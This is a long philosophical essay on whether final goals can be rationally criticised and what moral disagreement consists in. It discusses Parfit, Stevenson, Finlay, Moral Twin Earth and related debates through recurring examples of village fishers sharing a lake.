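Suppose a man wants one race to prosper at the expense of all others because he believes its members are born more intelligent. A biologist shows him that this is false. If the man then gives up his goal, he probably held a more basic principle, such as that the welfare of intelligent people matters most, and applied it to false information. If he keeps his goal and looks for another theory to support it, the belief was only an excuse. Either way, the biologist has not refuted his final goal.

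But a final goal can depend on a false belief that its beneficiary exists. Suppose the villagers limit their fishing because they believe that overfishing makes a lake spirit suffer, and they care about the spirit for its own sake. If there is no spirit, nothing they do could achieve their goal. Hume allowed for this in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, where he wrote that a passion can be unreasonable if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist.

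Parfit describes a more general test, under which an aim gives a person good reasons only if he would keep it if he knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. The aim of the lake spirit's worshippers would fail this test, but Nero's might pass.

### Self-defeating goals

Showing that a goal defeats itself would be a powerful criticism, because the critic would not have to assume a rival goal. Parfit distinguishes two ways a theory about what people should do can be self-defeating.

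A theory is indirectly self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well because they are always disposed to pursue them. A man who acts only for his own benefit may end up friendless and miserable. This gives him a reason to become less selfish, but the reason is that he would be better off, so his final goal has not changed.

A theory is directly self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well when they all successfully follow it. Parfit illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two people separately about a joint crime and neither one's choice can affect the other's.

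| | B confesses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A confesses | Both get 10 years | A goes free, B gets 12 years |
| A stays silent | A gets 12 years, B goes free | Both get 2 years |

If B confesses, A gets 10 years by confessing and 12 by staying silent. If B stays silent, A goes free by confessing and gets 2 years by staying silent. Confessing therefore saves A two years whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two egoists will confess and serve 10 years each, although they would have served 2 each if both had stayed silent.

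Parfit did not think this refuted egoism. Each prisoner wanted to do as well as possible for himself, and did so, given what the other did. Egoism is a theory about what each individual should do, and a group that follows it may not succeed. But Parfit added that egoists choosing a code to teach in schools would have to vote against egoism. If a moral code has to be something a group can share, this is a good reason to deny that egoism is one, but it doesn't give the egoist a reason to care about anyone else.

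The argument is more troubling for ordinary family duties. Parfit imagines two parents, strangers who can't communicate, who each have four children in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Whatever the other parent does, each will have one more surviving child if they save their own. But if both do this, they save only two children in all, when they could have saved six by each saving three of the other's.

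Parfit thinks people can't defend common-sense morality as he defended egoism, because a morality is supposed to say how everyone should act. He proposes revising common-sense morality so that, in such cases, everyone should ideally do what best achieves each person's moral aims. He admits that loving parents might be unable to let their own child die, and that it is better on the whole for parents to love their children this much.

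His revision also covers cases where only some people will cooperate. Suppose again that each of 101 fishermen can catch 50 extra fish at a cost of one fish to each of the others. If *k* of them hold back for their children's sake, each gives up 50 fish but gains *k* − 1 from the restraint of the others. If *k* − 1 is more than 50, their children are better fed than if nobody had held back, so at least 52 of them must hold back. Parfit thinks that a fisherman who expects at least that many to hold back, himself included, ought to join them, even though he could feed his own children better by catching the extra fish.

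Someone who thinks of duties as Ross did could reply that a duty is not an aim, so things can turn out badly even when people do their duty perfectly. Parfit accepts something like this for trivial promises. But he thinks it plainly matters whether children eat, and that a morality in which this didn't matter would be a set of pointless rules for testing obedience.

Even if Parfit is right about families, his argument gives parents no reason to change their goals. They should still want their own children to live, but they should act differently to achieve this. He also shows that a goal everyone shares can never be directly self-defeating. If people's acts together achieve the goal as well as possible, nobody could have served it better by acting differently, so everyone has followed it successfully. This is true whether they all want every creature to flourish or all want every creature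 to suffer.

### Clashes with other convictions

A person's final goal can also conflict with a judgment she is surer of. Suppose a villager thinks the village should aim only at the welfare of its founding families. She is also certain that it would be wrong to leave a shipwrecked stranger to drown, even if no founding family would ever know or care. She could abandon her judgment about the stranger or widen her goal. If she is surer of the judgment, she has reason to widen the goal, and she doesn't need a further goal to justify the change.

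Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium, Rawls's name for it. A person begins with judgments about particular cases and general questions, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises both until they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that fitting together requires more than consistency, because some of the beliefs must support or explain others. New considerations can still upset the result.

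If the original judgments are bad, reflective equilibrium may only make them more coherent. Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, call this the "Garbage-In, Garbage-Out Objection." Szutta (2013), in *Metoda refleksyjnej równowagi. Część II*, defends the method against the similar charge that considered judgments merely reflect people's culture and biases, and that making them coherent does not make them more credible.

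Rawls tried to keep out the worst judgments by setting aside those that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. This would exclude many of a slaveholder's judgments about slavery, but it would do less to exclude Jonathan Edwards's judgments about hell, which he reached calmly after years of study.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that every inquiry, including science, starts from beliefs that might be wrong. But scientists keep making new observations that often surprise them, while a person's new moral judgments may come from the same upbringing as the old ones. Reflective equilibrium can therefore correct a final goal, but only if its holder has some conviction that conflicts with it. Huck Finn might have found such a conflict if he had treated his feelings for Jim as evidence.

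### Richardson on reasoning about ends

The American philosopher Henry Richardson gave a fuller account of how people can reason about ends. In a review that shares the title of Richardson's 1994 book, *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Garver describes three objections to such reasoning that Richardson tried to answer. The first is that people can deliberate only about how to achieve their ends, not about the ends themselves. The second is that nobody can choose rationally between conflicting ends without a common measure of their value. The third is that justification must stop at an ultimate end that reasoning cannot change.

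Garver gives the example of someone who wants to be a doctor, learns more about what this involves, and comes to prefer law school. A follower of Hume could say that she always had a deeper end, such as interesting work, and merely found a better means to it. But she may have had only a vague idea of what interesting work was until she compared the two careers.

In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) calls making an end more definite "specification," and distinguishes it from deducing a verdict from a rule and from finding a means to an end. Suppose the villagers agree that their village should live well, but have never asked who belongs to it. If they decide that the goal is for everyone who depends on the lake to have enough to eat, they have settled what they are aiming at, without deducing it from the old goal or finding a means to that goal.

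A specification could be arbitrary, since the villagers might just as easily have decided that only the founding families belong. Richardson's thesis, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes choosing the specification that best fits all of a person's ends. If the villagers also value hospitality and peace with their neighbors, the wider goal fits better.

Richardson thinks the same holistic reasoning can apply to ultimate ends. Garver compares this with Charles Taylor's account of a good life. Such a life might include contemplation, politics and a well-run household, and it is good partly because it includes these things, whose own value does not come from contributing to it. If so, a person who discovers the value of friendship can revise her whole idea of a good life, even though she has no higher goal from which to derive the change.

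This is a good answer to the claim that people can't deliberate about final ends, but it helps less against someone whose ends are all bad. A fisher who cares only about himself will specify his own good selfishly, and that specification will fit his other ends well. Hare's fanatic is also hard to persuade, because he already puts his ideal above everything else he wants.

### Arbitrary goals

Hume claimed it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Parfit tried to refute this kind of view by imagining a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs about pain, time or who will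 suffer it, and he knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. Parfit thinks the man is irrational, because the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

In another of Parfit's examples, a man cares greatly about everyone who lives within a mile of his home and very little about anyone farther away. He gives generously after a flood three-quarters of a mile away, but gives nothing after one a mile and a quarter away. Parfit calls this irrational too, because the man draws an arbitrary line and distance is not a difference between the victims themselves.

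The American philosopher Sharon Street replied in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference." According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguished two ways to imagine the man. In one, his preferences change at midnight, and he wakes on Tuesday horrified by what he has arranged. His earlier self and his Tuesday self are then almost like two people in conflict, and the earlier one may be mistreating the other rather than reasoning badly.

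In Street's other version, a man named Indy feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it. Perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, he becomes as detached from it as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, so it seems sensible for him to schedule his operations then.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy is a different kind of case, because his Tuesday pains don't feel as bad as his other pains. To isolate the effect of the calendar, it offers him a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences:

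1. On Tuesday, the machine will make him suffer intensely. It will also convince him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
2. On Wednesday, the machine will make him suffer moderately.

Either Indy chooses Wednesday, in which case he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, or he chooses Tuesday and no longer seems sensible. The choice isolates what Parfit had in mind, but it doesn't prove that choosing Tuesday is irrational, because it relies on readers finding that as absurd as Parfit did.

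Street was defending a broader view, that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values. Allan Gibbard had imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, a tyrant who wants above all to torture people and has no values that conflict with this. Street accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture people, though she can add that everyone else would have excellent reasons to stop him. Anyone who thinks that the victims' agony gives Caligula himself a reason to stop, whatever he cares about, must reject her view.

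If Parfit is right, arbitrariness can be a fault in a final goal, because the man's indifference to Tuesdays doesn't depend on anything else he wants. But few real moral codes draw such arbitrary lines. Parfit doesn't think it irrational to care more about one's own community than about strangers, and he says that having no concern for others may be deplorable without being irrational. His test would count against a village that ignored everyone living more than a mile from the lake, but not against an egoist.

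### Self-evident principles

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or feels. If they are right, a final goal can be mistaken even if its holder is well informed and completely coherent, but it is difficult to find out which goals are mistaken.

Sidgwick looked for principles that were self-evident. He required them to be clear and precise, to remain self-evident after careful reflection, to be consistent with one another, and to win agreement from other competent judges. He thought a few very general principles passed:

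- If an act is right for one person, it is right for any similar person in similar circumstances.
- People should care equally about all parts of their own lives, apart from differences in certainty.
- From "the point of view of the universe," one person's good matters no more than another's, so a rational being should aim at the good of all.

The last of these seems to make egoism false. But Sidgwick also accepted the egoist's principle, and he could not show that either principle outranked the other. As Parfit notes, Sidgwick thought that what is right and what is rational were in the end the same question. He therefore could not say, as many later philosophers would, that egoism is rational but immoral. He ended the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) by saying that the attempt to frame a perfect ideal of rational conduct was doomed to fail.

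Parfit tried to weaken egoism by attacking it from two directions. An egoist asks why he should give weight to aims that are not his. Someone who cares only about what he wants today can ask the egoist why he should give weight now to aims that he does not have now. If the egoist answers that reasons extend across time, a moralist can reply that they also extend across people. The egoist could still answer that he will be the same person next year, an answer Sidgwick couldn't refute. Parfit therefore argued later in *Reasons and Persons* that being the same person matters less than people suppose.

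Richardson criticized Sidgwick's method for a different reason. According to Garver, he thought Sidgwick wrongly assumed that the most authoritative principles must also be the most general. Many people are surer that they should pull a particular child out of a pond than of any principle about the universe. A realist who trusts such judgments can reject egoism because of what it implies about the child, but the egoist may not share those judgments.

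### Mill's proof and Moore's open question

Mill thought that an ultimate end could not have an ordinary proof, but in *Utilitarianism* he offered considerations in favor of happiness. His argument has three steps:

1. The only evidence that something is visible is that people see it. Similarly, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Each person desires their own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person.
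2. The general happiness is therefore a good to all people taken together.
3. People desire nothing else for its own sake, except as a part of happiness. Someone who loves virtue for itself, for instance, has come to find happiness in it.

Moore objected that "visible" means "able to be seen," but "desirable" means "worth desiring," and people desire many things that aren't worth desiring. Mill can reply that he was talking about evidence rather than meaning. What people want after long experience may be fallible evidence of what is worth wanting, but it is hard to think of anything better. But this reply gives some support to any goal that people deeply want, including a fanatic's.

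The second step matters more for the question of whose welfare counts. Mill explained in a letter that he meant only that if each person's happiness is a good, the sum of everyone's happiness must be a good. An egoist can accept that each person's happiness is good for that person and still deny that anyone has a reason to promote the sum. The third step is also doubtful, because it counts whatever people want for its own sake as part of their happiness.

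Moore's own argument was more general. If "good" just meant "pleasant," asking whether pleasure is good would be like asking whether pleasure is pleasant. But a person who understands both words can sensibly wonder whether all pleasure is good, including a torturer's. Moore thought the same kind of question would stay open for any other natural property, and concluded that nobody can define "good" in such terms.

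Critics reply that two words can refer to the same thing even if people don't realize it. People once wondered whether water was H₂O, though it was H₂O all along. Goodness might likewise be pleasure, even though the words differ in meaning. Moore's argument shows at most that nobody can make pleasure the right goal by definition, which leaves open whether it is the right goal. The same is true of the survival of the tribe or the flourishing of all life.

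### Harris and the worst possible misery

The neuroscientist Sam Harris argued in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that the well-being of conscious creatures is the only intelligible basis for morality. He thinks nothing could matter in a universe of rocks, because nothing in it could affect anyone's experience. He says that if the word "bad" means anything, it must apply to the worst possible misery for everyone. Every other state is better, he argues, and facts about the world and about minds determine how to move from worse states to better ones, so scientists can study morality.

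The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah asked in a review how Harris knew that the right act is the one that most increases well-being, and whether he meant total or average well-being. Ryan Born, who won an essay contest that Harris held for his critics, argued that science can't establish the basic value judgment behind Harris's project. Harris answered that every science rests on assumptions it can't prove. Physicists value evidence and logic, and doctors value health. Nobody thinks medicine is unscientific because a doctor can't prove to a skeptic that health is worth having.

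Harris's comparison with medicine is a reasonable defense of studying well-being scientifically, but it doesn't show that other goals are unintelligible. Mill had made the same comparison to explain why an ultimate end cannot be proved. People who don't accept Paul Taylor's view can still understand his claim that draining a marsh is bad for the reeds and that this matters for their sake. Harris could say that the claim is false, but he would then need an argument that doesn't depend on its being unintelligible.

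Harris's example of the worst possible misery for everyone is also too easy a case. An egoist thinks it is bad because he is miserable, a nationalist because his nation is, and a utilitarian because everyone is. They disagree only when some people can gain at the expense of others, as with the fisher and the towns downstream. The example does count against someone who denies that anything is bad, but few people in real moral disputes hold that view.

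Even complete knowledge of the moral facts might not settle what to do. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane, 2026) describes two communities that use different normative concepts. Killing one person to save five fits the first community's concept, while letting the five die fits the second's. Both communities may know everything about what fits each concept, but they still act differently, and "the problem of what to do is the same." A realist can answer that only one concept picks out what people really ought to do. Clarke-Doane challenges the realist to explain how that fact would settle the matter for someone guided by the other concept.

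### What relativists and expressivists can mean

A relativist can call another person's goal wrong by the relativist's own code or by that of the other person's society. Gilbert Harman thought that some judgments also imply that the other person has reasons to act differently. He found it odd to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the murder of the Jews, because this suggests that Hitler accepted principles that gave him a reason not to. Harman was still willing to call Hitler evil. A relativist of this kind can condemn and fight a man whose goal is monstrous, but can't say that the man has overlooked a truth that holds for everyone.

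Expressivists, a kind of non-cognitivist, can call a goal wrong to express their disapproval of it, even when the people who hold the goal don't share that disapproval. The philosopher Simon Blackburn says that a person can condemn cruelty even in an imaginary world where everyone, including that person, approves of it. The expressivist can therefore say that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone thought. For Blackburn, this claim is itself a moral judgment rather than a report of a fact independent of all attitudes.

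Expressivists have a harder time explaining how their own final goals could be mistaken. Blackburn suggested that when I wonder whether one of my moral views is wrong, I am wondering whether I would give it up if I became better informed, more sensitive or more imaginative. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that some of my views might survive every change I would regard as an improvement. Blackburn's suggestion then seems to imply that those views could not be wrong, although other people's equally stable views could be. Blackburn denies that he is committed to this and says that an expressivist can admit to being fallible like anyone else, though a coherent Caligula could also admit this and go on torturing people.

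## Whether people with different goals really disagree

When a victim tells the coherent Caligula that torture is wrong, whether she really contradicts him depends on what each of them means by "wrong." In a milder case from the village, the lake warden says that closing the lake would be right, and the fisher with the biggest boat says that it would not. If the warden uses "right" to mean "best for all life," her claim is true on the village's figures. If the fisher uses it to mean "best for me," his claim is also true, because closure would leave him worse off than any other policy. They would then not be contradicting each other, just as two people aren't when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not."

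Suppose the warden instead argues with the villager who dropped a minus sign and concluded that the village quota would be best for all life. Both are talking about the same total, so at most one of them can be correct, and checking the sum will show which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes a simple theory under which all moral disputes are like the one with the fisher. Jane says eating meat is wrong, which under this theory means only that she disapproves of it. Eric says it is permissible, meaning that he doesn't disapprove, so both statements can be true. G. E. Moore objected that people like Jane and Eric plainly disagree, so the theory is false. Relativists who say that moral words refer to the speaker's own standards can answer part of the objection, because two people who share a standard can contradict each other about what it allows.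 But they still have to explain disputes between people with different standards.

### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) thought that people could disagree without contradicting each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he held that people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true, and in attitude when their desires, plans or feelings cannot all be satisfied. In both cases, someone must also want or need to bring the two sides into agreement. Two friends who want to dine together disagree in attitude if one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one. A mother and her son may agree about how dangerous football is and still disagree about whether he should play.

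Whether people with different goals disagree depends partly on whether they try to get others to share those goals. Supporters of rival teams want results that cannot both happen, but few would say they disagree, since neither side expects the other to switch teams.

Stevenson's main example was a dispute over wages. A union wants a raise and the company opposes it, so they disagree in attitude. They probably also disagree in belief, such as about how far the cost of living has risen and how much the company earns. Stevenson thought the disagreement in attitude made the dispute a moral one. It determines when the dispute is over and which facts are relevant, because neither side has any reason to mention a fact that wouldn't change anyone's attitude.

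Suppose a company and its workers are in a dispute over pay, and both come to accept that the cost of living has risen by 6 percent and that the company could afford a 6 percent raise. If the company refused only because it thought it couldn't pay, it will agree to the raise. But if its owners care more about dividends than about how their workers live, they can accept these facts and still refuse. A new belief can change what someone wants, but it doesn't logically have to, and the same fact may change one person's mind and not another's. The two sides might also end the dispute without agreeing on the facts, by settling on 4 percent while still disagreeing about the company's earnings.

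Stevenson concluded that the growth of science might leave many disputes about values permanently unsolved. Yale denied him tenure in the 1940s, apparently because he thought reasoning could not resolve some moral disputes.

Stevenson argued that attitudes are essential to moral judgment. He imagined a man whose critics persuade him that what he did was wrong, and who says that this makes him more eager to do it again. His critics would suspect him of mocking conventional morality and would not feel that he agreed with them, because they had wanted him to disapprove of what he did. Many philosophers reply that a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong without caring. If they are right, some moral judgments involve no attitude of the kind Stevenson described, and a clash of attitudes cannot explain every moral disagreement.

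### The missionary and the cannibals

*Moral realism, disagreement, and conceptual ethics* (Klenk, 2021) discusses Hare's invented and now rather dated example of people who praise by different standards. A missionary uses "good" to praise gentle people, while a tribe of cannibals uses its own word of praise for those who collect the most scalps. Hare thought it obvious that they disagree about what kind of person to admire. But if "good" partly meant "doing no murder" in the missionary's English, and the cannibals' word partly meant "productive of maximum scalps," there would be no dispute, because the missionary could agree that the tribe's word, so defined, fits people who collect the most scalps. Hare concluded that the two words have the same meaning because people use both to commend, whatever standards they apply.

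In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons gave a more careful example, Moral Twin Earth. They were arguing against the view that moral words refer to natural properties in roughly the way that "water" refers to H₂O. Hilary Putnam had imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup, which he called XYZ. When the inhabitants call this liquid "water," their word refers to XYZ, so they are not mistaken about H₂O.

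Now suppose "right" refers to whatever property of actions guides people's praise and blame. In the version in *moral twin earth* (2011), people on Earth are guided by whether an action maximizes happiness, while people on Moral Twin Earth are guided by whether it conforms to Kant's categorical imperative, the demand to act only on principles you could will everyone to follow. A visitor from Earth says it is right to lie to a dying man to comfort him, and her host says it is not. If "right" worked like "water," both could be speaking truly about different properties. Yet most people who hear the story think the visitor and her host disagree.

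Horgan and Timmons made the two planets alike in other ways. The Twin Earthlings use their moral words to reason about people's well-being, and they usually treat what is "right" as the most important consideration in deciding what to do. Elliott and Isserow show in *Moral Kombat* how much our interpretation of moral words depends on these similarities. If people on another world called an act "right" only when it involved vigorous exercise, and said that doing one's "obligations" regularly would burn fat, we would decide they were talking about fitness.

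*Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) reports that several critics accept that the visitor and her host do not disagree. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the example stops being convincing once someone fills in the details. As a compromise, it suggests that even if "right" refers to different properties on the two planets, their inhabitants could still disagree about the last "ought" before action, the judgment that settles what to do.

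The two stories make it hard to believe that a difference in standards ends a dispute. They are much weaker evidence for Hare's explanation, that both sides mean the same thing by their words, because a clash of attitudes would give the same impression.

### One "ought," two ends

In *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement*, Stephen Finlay (2014) accepts that people with different goals often say different things with the word "ought," and tries to explain why they disagree anyway. On his "end-relational" theory, to say that someone ought to do something is roughly to say that doing it makes a certain end more likely than doing anything else would. Speakers seldom state the end, because listeners can usually tell what it is.

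In one of Finlay's examples, Frank is cutting down a tree so that it will fall on his neighbor's house, in revenge for the poisoning of his dog. Dora tells him that he ought to stop. Frank answers, "No, I ought to do this."

| | Chance that the house escapes damage | Chance that Frank gets his revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Frank stops | 99% | 5% |
| Frank keeps chopping | 10% | 90% |

"Frank ought to stop" is true if the end is to protect the house, because stopping raises the chance of that from 10 to 99 percent. The same sentence is false if the end is revenge. Dora and Frank could both accept every number in the table, and each could admit that what the other said was true in the sense intended. Finlay locates their disagreement in what they reveal by speaking:

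1. Dora says, in effect, that the house is most likely to survive if Frank stops.
2. It is obvious that she wants the house to survive.
3. Her remark therefore shows that she wants Frank to stop.
4. Frank's reply shows, in the same way, that he wants to continue.
5. He cannot do both, so their wishes conflict.

Expressivists also explain moral disputes by conflicting attitudes, but they think the attitudes are part of what moral words mean, while Finlay thinks listeners infer them from the circumstances. People often disagree in this indirect way. If one friend says, "We ought to go stargazing at eight," and another answers, "Daylight savings started today," the second has rejected the plan without contradicting what the first said.

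Finlay has a further reason for thinking that two true statements can conflict. Angie's kidnapper will have her tortured to death unless she puts one of two six-chambered revolvers to her head and pulls the trigger once. She knows that the left one holds one bullet and the right one holds three, so her chance of survival is five in six with the left and one in two with the right. She concludes that she ought to use the left. Bertie, a fellow captive, knows that five people have fired the left revolver since it was loaded, without spinning the cylinder, and survived, so the next shot will be fatal. He whispers that she ought to use the right.

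Bertie surely disagrees with Angie. But Angie was right, given what she knew, that the left revolver offered the better chance, and Bertie need not deny it. They also share the goal of her survival. If Finlay is right about this case, every theory has to explain how people can disagree while both speaking truly, and the problem is not limited to people with different goals.

Angie would give way as soon as she understood that Bertie knew more, because she wants whatever advice is most likely to keep her alive. Frank has no such reason to give way to Dora. Dora does not know more than he does about trees or houses, and he prefers his own goal to hers.

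Finlay's account has trouble explaining how people express moral disagreement. If Ben says, "I like Mexican," while he and Chloe are choosing a restaurant, she can't reply, "That's false, I like Thai," although their wishes conflict. But people do say "That's false" about moral claims they reject. Finlay (2017), in *Disagreement Lost and Found*, answers that everybody knows that "I" refers to the speaker, while few people notice that "ought" depends on an end. People who reject a moral claim therefore assume that they are denying exactly what the other person said. He adds that in experiments, many people hesitate to call either side of a moral dispute mistaken once they know that the two sides have different standards. The explanation is reasonable, but it requires most people to be somewhat confused about a word they use every day.

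Francén (2022), in *Moral Disagreement and Practical Direction*, points to a different gap, which is that people may disagree morally even when their wishes don't clash. A woman who judges it wrong to eat meat might be so depressed that she has no wish to avoid it or to see others avoid it, yet she still seems to disagree with a man who thinks eating meat is fine. Francén compares moral judgments with shopping lists and assembly instructions, which people can follow or fail to follow whatever anyone wants. On this account, two people disagree if some act would accord with one person's judgment and go against the other's. Taking out the boat, for example, accords with the fisher's judgment and goes against the warden's. This keeps Stevenson's idea that moral conflict is practical without requiring either person to feel anything. However, two recipes for the same soup can give a cook incompatible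 directions without disagreeing, so Francén's condition cannot fully explain disagreement in general. Francén proposes it mainly for judgments about what is right, wrong or obligatory, and tentatively suggests extending it to other disagreements about values and norms.

### Arguments about how to use a word

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that many moral disputes are partly about which meaning a word should have. They call this "metalinguistic negotiation." People may argue about whether a racehorse is an athlete even though they agree about how fast it runs and how it trains. They care because calling something an athlete implies that it deserves a certain kind of praise. More is at stake with a word like "torture." If everyone expects the law to ban whatever counts as torture, a dispute about whether to call an interrogation method torture is also a dispute about whether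 to permit it.

The word "right" has even wider effects, because villagers praise people who do what is right and teach their children to do the same. The warden and the fisher might know that they use the word for different things, and each still have good reason to want the other villagers to adopt their use. On this view they really disagree, because they are competing over what an important word will mean in the village.

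Finlay agrees that such contests over how to use words are common, but he doubts that they are what people mean by moral disagreement. Dora is worried about what Frank is doing to the house, not about how he talks. People can also disagree without ever talking to each other. Finlay imagines Jeremy telling John that one ought not to tell the truth to axe-wielding maniacs, while Immanuel tells Gottfried that one ought to. Jeremy and Immanuel disagree, even though Jeremy may have no opinion about how Immanuel and Gottfried should use "ought."

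In another of Finlay's examples, the two kinds of dispute are completely separate. Two people both oppose deporting undocumented immigrants, but they disagree about whether a politician should keep saying that the country ought to round them up. One hopes the politician will, because this alienates reasonable voters. The other wants the politician to stop, because it increases racial tension.

Agreement is a problem for Plunkett and Sundell's view too. One villager supports the catch limit for the sake of the fish and another because it gives every family a fair share. They agree that nobody ought to exceed it. If moral agreement meant agreeing on which standard "ought" should stand for, the two villagers would have no moral agreement. Finlay can explain their agreement by saying that both want the limit kept.

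If the warden and the fisher are arguing about which meaning "right" should have, the same problem also arises for "should", which starts a regress. She might mean that using "right" her way would be better for all life, and he might mean that using it his way would be better for him. A clash of attitudes is again the most natural explanation of their dispute.

### Arguments about how to cooperate

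Klenk combines Plunkett and Sundell's idea with the hypothesis that moral language evolved to help people cooperate for mutual benefit. If both are right, people who argue about a moral word may have the same aim and disagree only about which use of the word would best achieve it. Their dispute would be practical, like that of climbers who all want to get down a snowy hillside safely but argue fiercely about whether to wear crampons.

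Klenk distinguishes two kinds of dispute about the word "torture." In the first, two people agree that calling a practice torture would get it banned but disagree about whether to ban it, so their dispute about the word reflects a disagreement about what they want. In the second, they agree that the law should ban all torture but disagree about whether calling this practice torture would have that effect. Klenk expects the second kind to be common, because he thinks people generally want the benefits of cooperation. In these disputes, one side is mistaken about what will work, and better evidence could show which.

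Klenk believes that most apparently deep moral disputes are like this, but he argues only that some are. He concedes that a moral disagreement might remain even after people settle their disagreement about words.

The lake example shows where his explanation is likely to fail. Villagers who all want the fishing to last may disagree only about which rule will best preserve it. But the village quota and the quota shared with the downstream towns are both cooperative schemes. The village quota is better for the villagers and worse for everyone downstream, so a shared desire to cooperate does not determine whom to cooperate with. That desire has even less influence on the fisher, who does best with no limit.

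### Conflicting beliefs behind different words

Elliott and Isserow think philosophers have looked for disagreement in the wrong place. They use "dispute" for what people say to each other and "disagreement" for a conflict between their beliefs. People can have either without the other. In one example, Kano, who is from another world, tells Sonya, who is from Earth, that it is fine to torture puppies. Sonya is horrified until she learns that "torture" means "play with" in his language, so the two had a dispute without a disagreement.

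In another case, Kano says that people may torture conscious beings for fun, but he uses "conscious" to mean "able to speak." Sonya has misunderstood him, yet they still disagree. He thinks that people may torture anything that can speak, and she thinks that nobody may torture any conscious being for fun. Since some conscious beings can speak, these beliefs conflict however Kano and Sonya word them.

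Elliott and Isserow apply this to Moral Twin Earth as follows:

1. Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory, which is true given what her people mean by "obligatory."
2. Kano says that it is not obligatory, which is true given what his people mean.
3. Each thinks that obligations, in their own sense, provide especially weighty reasons that have nothing to do with self-interest.
4. Sonya therefore believes that there are usually such reasons to give to charity, and Kano believes that there are not.
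5. They mean the same thing by "reason," so at most one of these beliefs is true.

This account has an advantage over Stevenson's and Finlay's because it treats the dispute as a conflict of beliefs as well as wishes. It explains why Sonya thinks Kano has missed something, not just that he wants something else.

The argument depends on the fifth step. A relativist will say that what counts as a weighty reason also varies with a person's goals. If Sonya means a weighty reason given the welfare of everyone, and Kano means a weighty reason given some other aim, both beliefs may be true. Elliott and Isserow reply that if the two peoples' ideas about reasons play similar parts in their lives but apply to different acts, their theories will probably conflict about something else, such as how people behave or what moves them. That may be true of two large communities, but it seems less likely for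 the warden and the fisher, who could agree about everything people do and feel and about what each policy would do to the lake. Clarke-Doane's two communities, which act differently despite knowing all the same facts, are a similar case.

### One subject, about which someone is wrong

Moral realists give the simplest answer, that the warden and the fisher are talking about the same thing and at least one of them is wrong about it. On this view, when Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it, their claims are incompatible, just as they would be if they disagreed about whether the Earth is more than four thousand years old. The philosopher Richard Boyd holds that there is "a single objective property" that everyone is talking about when they call things morally good. This explains why people say "That's false" to each other, and why it seems odd to use "right" to mean "best for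 me."

Realists can also explain why so many moral disputes last so long. People may disagree about an act's consequences, or resist a view that would condemn what they want to do. Parfit suggested that secular ethics is a young subject, held back by religion much as science once was. Realists find it harder to explain radical disagreement, which would persist even if both sides were fully informed and reasoned without error. They can still insist that one side is wrong, but they can't blame missing information or faulty reasoning.

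The main objection is that it is unclear what would make people with very different goals refer to the same property. Björnsson's *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk* compares two cases. If two people each multiply 936 by 724 and get the same answer, either both are right or both are wrong. If two hungry people each look for something tasty in a vending machine and both decide that there is something, one may be right and the other wrong, because each is looking for something that suits his own taste. Realists have to show that moral judgment is like the multiplication case.

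Björnsson considers several ways to show this and finds a difficulty in each:

- People may all be asking what they would accept after a process of reflection that made their beliefs fit together. But they might have different ideas of what that process involves and what evidence it should include.
- They may all be asking whether an act is of the same kind as clear cases of wrongdoing. But acts resemble one another in many ways, and two people might have different resemblances in mind.
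- They may intend to talk about whatever other people are talking about. But this leaves open whether other people have one subject, like people doing arithmetic, or many, like people choosing snacks.
- The word "good" may refer to human flourishing because flourishing has shaped how people use it, as Boyd proposes. But Boyd himself takes seriously the possibility that it refers to different and incompatible ways of flourishing.

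Björnsson concludes that there is currently little positive reason to think that all moral judgments are about a single subject, though he doesn't claim to have shown that they are not. Realists can fairly reply that the other theories have to explain away how moral argument seems to the people engaged in it. That counts in the realists' favor but isn't evidence that the shared subject exists.

### Heaps of pebbles

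Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, described people with a very different goal in a 2008 story, "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps." The creatures in the story care most about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, but they can't say what makes a heap correct. Heaps of 23 or 29 seem obviously correct to them. A great leader once proclaimed that 91 was correct, and educated opinion took centuries to turn against him. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

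Readers can work out that a heap is correct if its number is prime, though the creatures can't. The leader was wrong because 91 is 7 times 13, and the philosopher's argument was good because 1,957 is 19 times 103. The creatures' disputes with one another are therefore real disagreements with right answers, even though none of them can state the standard they all apply. The same might be true of two villagers who argue about fairness but can't define it.

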